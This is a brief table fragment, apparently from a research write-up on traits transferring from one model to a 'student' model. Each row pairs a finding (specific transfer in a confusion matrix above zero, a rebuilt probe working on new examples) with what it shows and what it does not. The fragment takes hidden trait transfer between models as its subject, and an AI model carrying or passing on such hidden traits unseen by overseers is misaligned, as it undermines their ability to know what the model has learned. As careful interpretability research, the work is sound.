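| Specific transfer in the confusion matrix is above zero | Traits moved separately from any general shift | That they are strong enough |
| A rebuilt probe works on new examples | The student represents the concept | That the student acts on it |
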